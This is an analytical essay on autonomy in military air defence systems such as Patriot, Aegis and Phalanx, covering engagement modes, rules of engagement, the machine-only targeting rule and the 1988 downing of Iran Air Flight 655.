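# What autonomous air defence shows about letting weapons choose machine targets on their own

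## Air defence, autonomy and the idea of machine-only targets

Air defence systems find and destroy hostile aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones before they reach a ship, a base or a city. Most consist of a radar, a computer and a launcher or gun. Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT invented the first automatic system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Radars and computers have improved since then, but the systems still work on the same principle.

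In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying Soviet-made missiles, and navies began to worry that their defences reacted too slowly. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) link such worries to a series of short-range "close-in" weapons: the Crotale (1978), the AK-630M (1979) and the Phalanx (1980). Once a crew has switched one of these to automatic, it can find a target and fire at it without further human action. Governments have tolerated this for more than four decades, on the understanding that the targets are missiles, rockets and aircraft rather than people.

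The systems are now ordinary military equipment. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic or semi-automatic air defences in 2017, 63 of them with more than one type. A narrower count from 2015, covering only defensive systems with a supervised automatic mode, came to at least 30 countries. Close-in weapons are the most common kind. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that more than 45 states have a total of 2,000.

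### From detection to assessment

Four systems come up repeatedly in arguments about this subject. Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends a wide area on land. Aegis is the combat system of many US Navy warships. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship, or sometimes a base, at short range. Iron Dome is an Israeli missile system that intercepts rockets. All four follow roughly the same sequence.

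The sequence begins with detection, when the radar sends out radio signals and picks up the echoes that objects return. The computer uses repeated echoes from one object to build a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed and direction. Every later step relies on the track, so an error in it carries through to all of them.

The computer then classifies the object it is tracking, mainly by trajectory and speed. According to SIPRI, Phalanx tests whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the defended point if it stays on its predicted path, and how fast it is going. The gun engages only objects within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust by hand. None of the three tests depends on what the object looks like or whether anyone is aboard.

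Identifying who an object belongs to is a separate task. Many missile systems carry IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. IFF can only confirm friends, because an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a civilian aircraft or a friend with a broken transponder. Crews therefore also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system, which uses them to work out zones where it can safely fire. Most close-in weapons don't have IFF.

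If several threats arrive together, the computer ranks them. A close-in gun generally takes the most imminent one first. Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land to determine whether it is worth intercepting. To engage a target, a Patriot battery calculates a point where its missile should meet it, launches, and sends corrections by radio until the missile's own radar takes over near the end of the flight, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes. The last step is to assess whether the shot worked and whether there is time for another.

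Computers can do nearly all of this in all four systems. The systems differ in whether a person or the computer fires the weapon. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns such as Phalanx normally fire automatically because they are the last line of defence, though the rules are mostly secret. Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defending their own ship against anti-ship cruise missiles. For Iron Dome and Patriot, the choice depends on the threat. Brookings, citing the Army's manual, reports that Patriot operators must now fire manually at aircraft and cruise missiles, while crews typically use the automatic mode against ballistic missiles and missiles that home in on radars.

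### Three levels of autonomy, one missile

Suppose an anti-ship missile is flying towards a frigate. In semi-autonomous operation, the ship's system detects and tracks the missile and may recommend a shot, but it does not fire until an operator selects the missile as a target. The interceptor can then home in unaided. In operator-supervised operation, the crew has already switched on the automatic mode, so the system selects the missile and fires while an operator watches and can stop it. If no operator is watching, or the operator cannot stop it, the system is an unsupervised autonomous weapon.

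These categories come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, whose operator can stop them but does not have to approve each shot.

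Under the directive, an operator has to select an individual target or a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A general class of targets does not count, so the frigate's crew did not select the target when, an hour earlier, they set the system to fire at anything with the speed and course of a cruise missile. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains the same distinction by the order of events. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating the weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its own target after a person activates it.

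Academic writers more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they define these terms differently. SIPRI puts the operator in the loop whenever the launch needs approval. Bode and Watts, adapting a five-step scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, put the operator in the loop only if a person deliberates about the target or picks it from a list. If the program picks the target and the person merely approves it, they call that "on the loop", because the person only reacts to the machine's suggestion and takes no active part in the selection. They add that when there are only seconds to decide, having to approve a shot can in practice become a brief chance to veto it.

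A weapon's level of autonomy also depends on its setting. A Patriot battery uses the same hardware in manual and automatic mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) makes the general point that autonomy lies partly in what a machine can do and partly in the decision to let it. A military can therefore widen or narrow what an air defence system is allowed to do overnight, without building anything.

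### Why speed drives automation

A radar at sea level cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. For an antenna at height *h* on a sphere of radius *R*, the horizon lies at a distance of about √(2*Rh*). The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, so engineers replace the Earth's true radius with one about a third larger, roughly 8,500 km. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the formula becomes 4.12 × √*h*. The target has height too, so the greatest distance at which the two are in line of sight is

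distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height).

If the frigate's antenna is 16 m above the water and the missile flies at 5 m, the square roots are 4 and about 2.24, which puts the horizon about 26 km away. A missile at 300 m/s, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 86 seconds, and one at 850 m/s covers it in 30. Raising the antenna to 30 m extends the horizon only to about 32 km, because the distance depends on the square root of the height. This gives the crew seven more seconds against the faster missile.

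The interceptor's flight has to fit into those 30 seconds, and so does a second shot if the first one misses. SIPRI gives the British Rapier missile system six seconds from detection to launch, and Bode and Watts report about the same for several other close-in systems, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1. They doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target in that time. The doubt is fair if the system fires as soon as it can, but the crew sometimes has longer than that. If the slower missile is detected right at the horizon, a crew could spend half a minute looking and still leave the system most of a minute. With the faster missile, the same delay would leave no time to fire. If five of the faster missiles cross the horizon together, an operator who approves shots one at a time has six seconds for each, and less once the interceptors' flight is counted. Military writers call this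 a saturation attack, and it is the strongest argument for letting the system fire on its own.

By the same arithmetic, an airliner gives the crew far more time. Cruising at 10,000 m, it comes above the frigate's horizon about 430 km away, and at 250 m/s it would take more than 28 minutes to arrive. Real crews get less time than that, because few radars reach so far and aircraft can fly low or turn late. Still, the argument from speed applies only to targets that appear late and approach fast. A system that mistakes an aircraft for a missile will act as if there were much less time than there is.

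### The machine-only rule

In 2012 a US Department of Defense directive formally allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", in local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle. The 2023 version's permission covers "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. The general machine-only rule is that a weapon may select and attack objects on its own, but never people. Some engineers and governments have proposed this rule for weapons of every kind.

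The intuition behind it has wide appeal. The target is a machine, the defended area is small, and a person is watching. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, concluded in a 2020 paper quoted by Bode and Watts that Iron Dome and Phalanx seem to stay within meaningful human control. This contested standard requires that people have enough information, time and power to decide on each use of force. The campaign noted that both systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, aim at munitions rather than people, and leave room for a human override.

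The law of war obliges attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that when the target is equipment, this is largely a matter of recognising objects. A weapon that attacks radars has to detect a radio signature, and an anti-missile system has to measure speed and heading, but neither has to work out whether a soldier is trying to surrender. The article concedes that such a weapon will sometimes hit a civilian object that fits its target profile, such as a construction vehicle in an area where it hunts tanks. It treats these errors as fairly predictable, so that commanders can decide when and where to accept the risk.

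Missiles and drones are uninhabited targets, but a piloted aircraft is both inhabited and an object. A rule that forbids selecting people therefore does not, as worded, forbid selecting the aircraft they are in. Radar measures position and movement, and the system infers from its classification whether there is a pilot. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing on the battery's radar. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The battery's screen showed the target as a missile, so the engagement appeared to comply with the machine-only rule.

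Crewed boats raise the same problem at sea. The shipborne Phalanx can also defend against fast attack craft, while its land-based version, the Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes the difference to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

The other two parts of the intuition, that the area is small and that a person is watching, hold better for some systems than for others. A close-in weapon with a reach of about 15 km covers a small area, but the Russian S-400 can reportedly engage targets up to 250 km away, a radius that in many regions includes civilian air routes. CNAS stresses that Patriot and Aegis crews can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. That safeguard depends on the crew noticing that something is wrong. They have little time to do so, and automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated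 system more than its record warrants, makes them more likely to miss it.

### What "drift" can mean

The fear that this permission will not stay contained often goes by the name of drift. The word covers at least three different events:

- Weapons that crews set to attack objects hit people by mistake, either because the object had people in it or because people were in the way.
- Governments loosen the written rules, for instance by allowing more kinds of target, larger areas or less supervision.
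- Armed forces deliberately let such weapons select people as targets.

Looser rules, deaths caused by air defence and the use of autonomous weapons against people are separate problems, so evidence for one is not evidence for another. An air-defence battery may destroy an airliner under rules that have not changed in twenty years. A government may relax its rules without anyone dying as a result. A force could also start hunting soldiers with autonomous weapons that have no connection to air defence. That would breach the machine-only limit, but the permission for autonomous air defence would not have caused the breach.

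Bode and Watts argue that standards for human control can loosen without any change in written rules. In their view, decades of running air defence systems have led militaries to regard a very reduced human role as normal, and this unspoken norm now undercuts the attempt to write meaningful human control into international law. Their evidence is a catalogue of 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated, and five incidents in which such systems brought down aircraft. The incidents are good evidence that crews can lose effective control. The catalogue rests on open sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and its compilers call the entries indicative rather than definite. It supports the claim that machines have taken over more of the work, but it is weaker evidence that officials elsewhere have lowered their standards as a result. The norm also concerns how closely people supervise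 a shot, not what the weapon may shoot at, so supervision could weaken even if every target remained a machine.

The guns themselves are not limited to machine targets. Russia's arms export agency advertises an upgraded version of the AK-630M, one of the original close-in weapons, for use against exposed troops and firing positions on shore. The agency is claiming that the gun can hit these targets, which does not imply that it would select soldiers without an operator.

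## Operating modes and rules of engagement

The design of a gun or missile system determines which targets it can hit, and orders determine which of those it may fire at on a given day. Commanders write most of these orders before any target appears. The orders, which armed forces call rules of engagement, set out when and within what limits a force may open fire.

In the American system, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the commander of the whole joint force approves the rules, and military lawyers check that they are legal. An area air defence commander runs the defence and decides how far down the chain of command to hand engagement authority, the power to decide whether to fire at a particular target. A single missile battery can usually decide to shoot at a ballistic missile, and the lowest-level short-range units can do the same against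 cruise missiles and drones. For enemy aircraft, though, the decision normally stays with the headquarters of an air defence sector or higher. Although this arrangement does not mention pilots, it means that someone outside the battery usually reviews a decision to fire at an aircraft with people aboard.

Under centralised control, which is normal for aircraft, a battery must ask permission to fire at each track. Under decentralised control, headquarters watches and steps in only when it sees a problem, such as two batteries firing at one target. A battery that has lost all contact with headquarters switches to "autonomous operations", in which its commander decides alone under the last orders received. "Autonomous" here describes the unit rather than the weapon, and the crew may still be firing every missile by hand.

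### Free, tight and hold

The main standing order is the weapons control status. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual on air and missile defence, define the three levels in the same way:

- Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it to.
- Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, a unit may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile.
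- Under *weapons free*, a unit may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly.

A crew may not fire on an unidentified aircraft under weapons tight, but may do so under weapons free. After a change from tight to free, the crew no longer has to establish that an aircraft is hostile before firing, and any aircraft not identified as friendly is a permitted target.

A status applies to a particular area and time, and it can vary with the weapon and the type of target. A battery may be at hold for aircraft and free for ballistic missiles at the same time. Commanders can also declare a free zone around an important government site while the airspace outside the zone stays at tight or hold. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, American forces generally pass on the status by voice and text chat rather than over the data links that connect their computers. People in each unit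 therefore have to hear about a change and apply it themselves.

Rules of engagement are more complicated in alliances and coalitions, because some countries join only on condition that their forces stay out of certain operations. American units can follow a multinational commander's rules if the Secretary of Defense agrees, but they keep their own right of self-defence. If the multinational and American rules appear to conflict on self-defence, the units follow the American rules until their chain of command resolves the conflict.

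### Friend, enemy or unknown

Under weapons tight and weapons free, the decision to fire depends on the object's identity, which can be established in two ways. One is positive identification, which relies on evidence about the object itself, such as an IFF reply, a visual sighting, a known point of origin, or a radar contact that matches a position an air controller has reported over a secure line.

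Procedural identification judges an aircraft by whether it follows the airspace plan. Planners assign friendly aircraft to particular corridors, heights, headings and times. Crews assume an aircraft is friendly as long as it keeps to these. If it doesn't, and nobody can positively identify it, they may assume it is hostile. Crews can therefore mistake an enemy aircraft for a friendly one if it flies in the right corridor at the right height, and can mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one if it is damaged or its pilot is lost.

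The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that relying on procedure alone raises the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft. They leave the choice to the commander, but say it may be justified, for example, when aircraft and cruise missiles attack together in large numbers, perhaps with nuclear, chemical or biological warheads, and a single one getting through could be catastrophic. They also describe formation assessment, which they call "guilt by association", in which a crew gives every aircraft in a group the identity of one of them.

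Commanders write down in advance what counts as hostile. The U.S. Army gives three examples of hostile aircraft: one that has begun to attack, one that appears to be in an attack posture, and one that is not giving the proper friendly code. The third is hard to reconcile with the limits of IFF, which can only confirm friends. The Army says crews "may" declare such an aircraft hostile, so the local criteria decide whether the missing code is enough. Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because they follow a distinctive path, and crews generally treat anything on that path as hostile.

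Patriot and Aegis can also assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this saves the crew work and time when the sky is crowded. They warn that it can also lead to fire on friends or civilians, or protect an enemy that the computer has labelled a friend.

### The self-defence exception

No weapons control status takes away the right of self-defence. Even under weapons hold, the most restrictive status, a crew may fire at something it believes is attacking. American commanders have the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act (an attack) or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of one). They should try to calm the situation if there is time, and use no more force than a decisive response requires.

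Radar crews have to infer intent largely from movement. An aircraft that descends towards a battery without answering calls may be starting an attack run, or it may have lost its radio and be trying to land at the airfield the battery protects. The weapons control status (hold, tight or free) matters most when the crew feels safe enough to wait, because all three settings permit firing in self-defence once the crew believes it is under attack.

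The exception also covers more than the unit itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff extend self-defence to other American forces nearby and anyone else named in the mission's rules. Under the more cautious U.S. Air Force doctrine, self-defence may or may not extend to others, and crews should check the operation's special instructions. This matters for a ship that escorts others or a battery that guards a base, because a crew that may defend more people can reasonably see more tracks as attackers.

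### Patriot's two settings

Patriot has separate settings for identification and engagement. According to an older U.S. Army manual, identification can be manual or automatic, and engagement can be semi-automatic or automatic. In manual identification, an operator labels a track friend, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, IFF response and electronic emissions. In automatic identification, the computer assigns the label using the same evidence.

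The engagement setting determines what the system does if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats, but the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, calls these management by consent and management by exception. A tactical control officer normally identifies the target and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile. In Bertuccelli's timeline for a missile attack, the officer has 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the target.

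John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot and other air defence systems for more than 35 years, describes Patriot's automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". Operators can leave it on or intervene, but they have few ways to influence how it selects targets. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else at that altitude could be confused with a warhead, whereas Patriot works lower down, among aircraft. Safeguard's designers could also accept almost any risk of error, because it would fire only in a nuclear war.

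### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis gives commanders finer control. Its crews use doctrine statements, which are rules stored in the ship's computer that specify what action to take when a track meets certain conditions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the main kinds with Patriot's modes. Three of them apply before any decision about firing. An IFF doctrine sends the coded question to every track in a given area. An identification doctrine labels tracks by location, speed, course and IFF reply. A drop-track doctrine removes tracks from the display if they look like clutter, such as echoes from bad weather. If the crew activates none of these, it identifies tracks by hand.

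Two more doctrines concern weapons. Under Auto SM, named after the ship's Standard Missile, the computer picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew, who fire by hand. Under Auto-Special, the computer fires on its own at any track that meets the set conditions, unless someone stops it. In this report's terms, Auto SM is semi-autonomous and Auto-Special is operator-supervised.

The commander chooses which doctrines to activate. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, counts four levels of autonomy in Aegis and notes that a commander can mix them, setting a stricter level for one expected threat than for another. A hypothetical Auto-Special statement might tell the computer to fire at any track that is within 30 km, closing on the ship, below 100 m, faster than 250 m/s and not answering IFF. The choice is cruder on Patriot, where the operators switch the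 mode, following Army guidance and their commanders' orders.

### Stopping an engagement

American air defenders have several orders for calling off a shot. "Hold fire", the emergency order, tells units to stop shooting and, if their equipment allows it, to prevent missiles already in flight from reaching the target. "Cease fire" ends the firing sequence but lets missiles in flight carry on, so it does not save a target that an officer recognises as friendly after launch. The Army normally uses it to keep two units from shooting at the same track.

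"Engage hold" prevents the automatic mode from firing at a single track while leaving the mode on for all others. Only Patriot and THAAD, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, have it. The order helps only if somebody has already identified the track as a problem.

Patriot crews can also put their launchers on standby, so that the computer has nothing to fire. But if the system is still in automatic mode and has an eligible target, returning a launcher to ready is in effect an order to shoot, as a crew discovered in one of the shootdowns of 2003.

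### A silent aircraft approaches a battery

Suppose that a friendly transport aircraft with a broken transponder is flying towards a Patriot battery at 200 m/s. The radar picks it up 72 km away, six minutes' flight from the battery. The pilot has left the assigned corridor to avoid a storm, and the local criteria treat an aircraft that is outside a corridor and not replying to IFF as hostile. The computer correctly classifies the track as an aircraft. The launchers are ready, the crew has set up the system to match its orders, and nobody steps in to stop it. Going by the definitions above, the outcomes are these:

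| Status | Semi-automatic engagement | Automatic engagement, crew identifies | Automatic engagement, computer identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Crew may fire only on order or in self-defence | No launch | No launch |
| Tight | Crew may fire after labelling the track hostile | Launch once an operator labels the track hostile | Launch with no further human act |
| Free | Crew may fire | Launch with no further human act | Launch with no further human act |

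Three of the nine combinations end in a launch with no further human action. In each, the last human decisions were to set the status, approve the criteria and switch on automatic mode, possibly hours before the transport took off. In the middle cell of the table, an operator who labels the track hostile may think they are only describing it, but labelling it releases the missile.

Brookings reports a rule that American crews fire on aircraft manually, so a crew should now be using semi-automatic mode. The U.S. Army says the order for such shots typically comes from higher command. With six minutes available, the crew could ask its headquarters about missing transports or have a fighter take a look.

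If the computer instead classifies the transport as a missile homing on the battery's radar, the restrictions on firing at aircraft no longer protect it. Crews typically use automatic mode against such missiles, and firing in self-defence is allowed even under weapons hold. The system could then launch without further human action in every row of the table.

An Aegis ship running the invented statement above would not fire automatically at the transport, which is too high and too slow. A friendly fighter with a failed transponder, flying towards the ship at 80 m and 260 m/s, would meet all five conditions once it came within 30 km. The statement's author intended it for cruise missiles, but the computer applies it to anything that moves like one.

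### Does the human decision lie in the criteria?

One defence of automatic modes is that people have already decided what to engage when they write the targeting criteria. They do this when they are not under attack, and lawyers and senior officers can check the criteria. The operator at the console may have less than a minute to decide and knows less about the wider battle.

Davidovic, a philosopher who works on military ethics, makes the most careful version of this argument. She compares an operator who targets one person because of where he is, what he carries and what he wears with an operator who tells a defence system to look for anyone who meets the same description. If the information is equally good, she sees no significant moral difference between the two. The choice should then depend on which works better, and she accepts that a person should confirm each target if that makes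 the system safer. Her example involves human targets, so it goes well beyond air defence, but her reasoning also applies to a doctrine statement.

She also doubts that a last-minute human check is worth as much as it seems. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. When the operators reject the machine's correct answers, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept them. The operator still approves each target, but the developers have arranged the conditions to produce that approval.

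The objection is that the people who write the criteria cannot foresee all the traffic the system will encounter, yet the criteria must classify every track. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

Sensible criteria for identifying hostile aircraft can still pick out mostly friendly ones when enemy aircraft are rare. Suppose 400 friendly aircraft cross a battery's area every day, and one in 400 is both outside its corridor and silent on IFF. One enemy aircraft comes every ten days and always fails both tests. Over ten days, the criteria mark ten friendly aircraft and one enemy as hostile, so about 91% of the aircraft marked are friendly. If 40 enemy aircraft arrive in a single day, the same criteria mark 40 enemies and one friendly aircraft, and the share of mistakes falls to about 2%. Whoever sets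 the criteria would therefore need to know in advance which situation the battery will face.

Commanders can adjust identification criteria and weapons control status during an operation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect that the criteria may need to change, and the status can be tight in one area and free in another. But these adjustments depend on someone noticing that the traffic has changed, and a crew that has seen only correct classifications for a week has little reason to look for a change.

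Davidovic's condition that the information be equally good roughly holds for ballistic missiles, because almost nothing else flies that path and an operator with 30 seconds will learn little that the radar has not already measured. It holds less well for the silent transport, because an operator with six minutes can find out things that no criterion covers. The case for deciding in advance is therefore strong for ballistic missiles. It is weak for aircraft, unless the operator would not have used the six minutes to learn more.

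### The Army and the Navy

The US Army and Navy have handled very similar technology in different ways. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army relied more on automation. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. The Navy kept its sailors more involved. In an Aegis air engagement, several sailors, both officers and enlisted, help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training material also warns them that parts of Aegis are prone to fail.

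When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode at all, according to Hawley. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army came out of the war confident in it. Hawley argued for caution in 1992 without success. The manual-fire rule for aircraft suggests that the Army has since returned to some of its earlier caution, so the contrast fits the early 2000s better than the present.

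The evidence for the contrast is also fairly thin. It rests largely on unclassified guidance and training documents, which show what each service wanted from its crews but not how often crews used each mode. One of them, a 1991 Navy training manual, covers the case of an aircraft that doesn't reply. It warns that the IFF equipment may be at fault and advises sending as many friendly aircraft as possible to the contact. If time is short and the correct reply doesn't come, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy. A sailor following that advice in a hurry would label the transport an enemy, as the computer would.

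## Airliners taken for attackers: Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis crew had labelled the airliner an enemy although its transponder was working normally. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, so it could compare what the radar measured with what the crew believed.

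### A gunfight under the flight path

In 1988, Iran and Iraq were at war and both were attacking merchant ships, while the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake. American commanders then told their captains they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. In the days before 3 July 1988, intelligence officers warned of an Iranian attack over the Fourth of July weekend and reported that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines.

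That morning the *Vincennes* sent a helicopter to watch some Iranian gunboats, and the helicopter's crew reported that the boats had fired at them. Captain Will Rogers took the cruiser towards the boats at high speed and opened fire at 06:43 UTC. Flight 655 took off for Dubai four minutes later, on a course almost directly over the ship.

Fogarty held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. Later writers put more of the blame on Rogers. Cox (2018), the Navy's chief historian, notes in *The Fog of War* that the cruiser had entered Iranian waters against standing orders. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the gunboats turned towards the cruiser at 06:42, a minute after Rogers had received permission to shoot at them. If so, he had helped to create the time pressure that was later used to excuse his decision.

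### Seven minutes

The table shows the tape data beside the crew's actions. Distances are in nautical miles (1.85 km each) and heights in feet, the units the crew used.

| Time (UTC) | Flight 655 on the tapes | Aboard the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 ft | Radar detects the aircraft, which starts out as "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | Operators report an F-14; a gun jams during the surface fight |
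| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | Rogers tells headquarters he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Warnings continue; late in this minute, a sailor begins to report a descent |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles, 12,370 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | Two missiles hit the airliner |

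The report of an F-14 came from a misread IFF signal. Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 answered in Mode III throughout, but the sailor responsible for identification also saw a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the sailor had selected the airliner on his screen at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The marker on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the IFF equipment kept reading replies from the distance of the runway until someone changed the range by hand. The Mode II code, which appeared only once, probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas and reached the ship because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

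The same sailor looked for the flight in a timetable but did not find it. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, and Cox adds that the room was dark and that a difference in time zones confused the search. When another officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

Even without the Mode II code, the airliner would have counted as a possible enemy. A standing instruction required American ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", although more than 1,000 airline flights crossed the Gulf area each week. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the inquiry that Rogers would have had to treat such a track as he treated a reported F-14. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, promised to correct the instruction.

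Recent experience also gave the crews reason to expect, wrongly, that the aircraft they were challenging was military. In the previous month, American ships had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners.

### The captain's decision

Rogers, not the automatic mode of Aegis, made this decision. He told his headquarters what he intended to do, waited when the aircraft reached 20 miles, and then turned the key himself. The officer coordinating air defence had trouble preparing the shot. According to the tapes, he repeatedly pressed the assign and engage buttons, and each time the computer prompted him to select a weapon. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" order in force.

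Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the computer's information, he "might not have engaged". The tapes contained the correct altitude and IFF code. The false information came from people's spoken reports, and Rogers, who was busy with the gunboats, depended on those.

Rogers gave more than a dozen reasons for believing he was under attack, including that the aircraft had come from an airfield with fighters, was heading for his ship, and was flying three or four miles off the centre of its airway. An airliner leaving Bandar Abbas for Dubai could easily have done all three. Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because it was not emitting the radar signals that a fighter might. He later discounted the lack of signals because an F-14 can attack with its radar off.

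The pilot's silence on the radio was also weak evidence. The *Vincennes* broadcast its warnings on distress frequencies, while the pilot, Mohsen Rezaian, was probably busy talking to air traffic controllers on other frequencies. American ships in the Gulf each had one radio for the civilian band, and retuning it could take an hour. Fogarty also found that the standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. The U.S. Naval Institute, citing the Navy's report to the international aviation authorities, says only one warning was unmistakably meant for Flight 655. The frigate USS *Sides* sent that warning 40 seconds before the launch.

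The *Sides* was 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, judged it harmless because it was slow and climbing, had no radar switched on, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. When he heard that Rogers meant to shoot, he assumed that Rogers, with the cruiser's better radar and intelligence team, knew something he did not, and he kept his assessment to himself. Carlson's task was easier because he was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying at him, but he reached the right answer from much the same data in the same few minutes.

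### A climb reported as a dive

Flight 655 climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it, but several sailors remembered it descending. The most insistent was a petty officer who coordinated tactical information. The captain received correct altitudes until 06:53:45. After that, the petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain this. They blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously bend the evidence to fit an event they expect, in this case an attack by an F-14. Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have been calling out the shrinking distance to the aircraft and his listeners may have mistaken the numbers for altitudes.

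A third explanation concerns track numbers. The *Vincennes* numbered the airliner 4474, while the *Sides* numbered it 4131. The ships' linked computers identified the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131. Minutes later, a friendly military aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away, received the number 4474. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and his crew correctly answered that it was descending at 450 knots, but they were describing the military aircraft, not the airliner. Dotterway's master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), compared the witnesses' memories statistically with the tapes. Her results supported this explanation, which Rogers also favoured, and she concluded that stress had mattered less than the inquiry had found.

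Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up because he found that no two aircraft had shared the track number 4131. That finding does not rule out a mix-up caused by the reuse of 4474, which his own timeline records. The timeline also shows that at 06:52 someone called up track 4474 for five seconds, when the aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported shooting down an F-14 flying at 445 knots, but Flight 655 never exceeded about 385.

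The match in speed is hard to dismiss, but the timing supports the mix-up as only a partial explanation. The computer dropped track 4474 forty seconds after that brief look, before the petty officer's altitude reports went wrong. The mix-up could explain the false speed and perhaps why sailors remembered a descent from about 20 miles. It does not explain well what the petty officer shouted in the last half minute. Expectation or misheard distances seem likelier causes of that.

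It is also uncertain how much the false report of a descent affected Rogers's decision to fire. Crist thought the final report of a dive might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted it. Rogers had announced that he intended to fire before he heard of any descent, which supports Crowe's view. But he then let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark without firing, so he had evidently not made up his mind.

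### What the display left out

*Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, traces the error back to the design of Aegis in the 1970s. A console showed an aircraft's altitude as a number, but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to compare two readings in his head or on paper during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the main contractor, RCA, had used similar systems on warships in the Vietnam War and pressed for a rate-of-change indicator, but RCA did not add one. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the written software requirements with the contractor in one meeting of a few hours. By the time sailors could try the system, it was too late to change the basic design.

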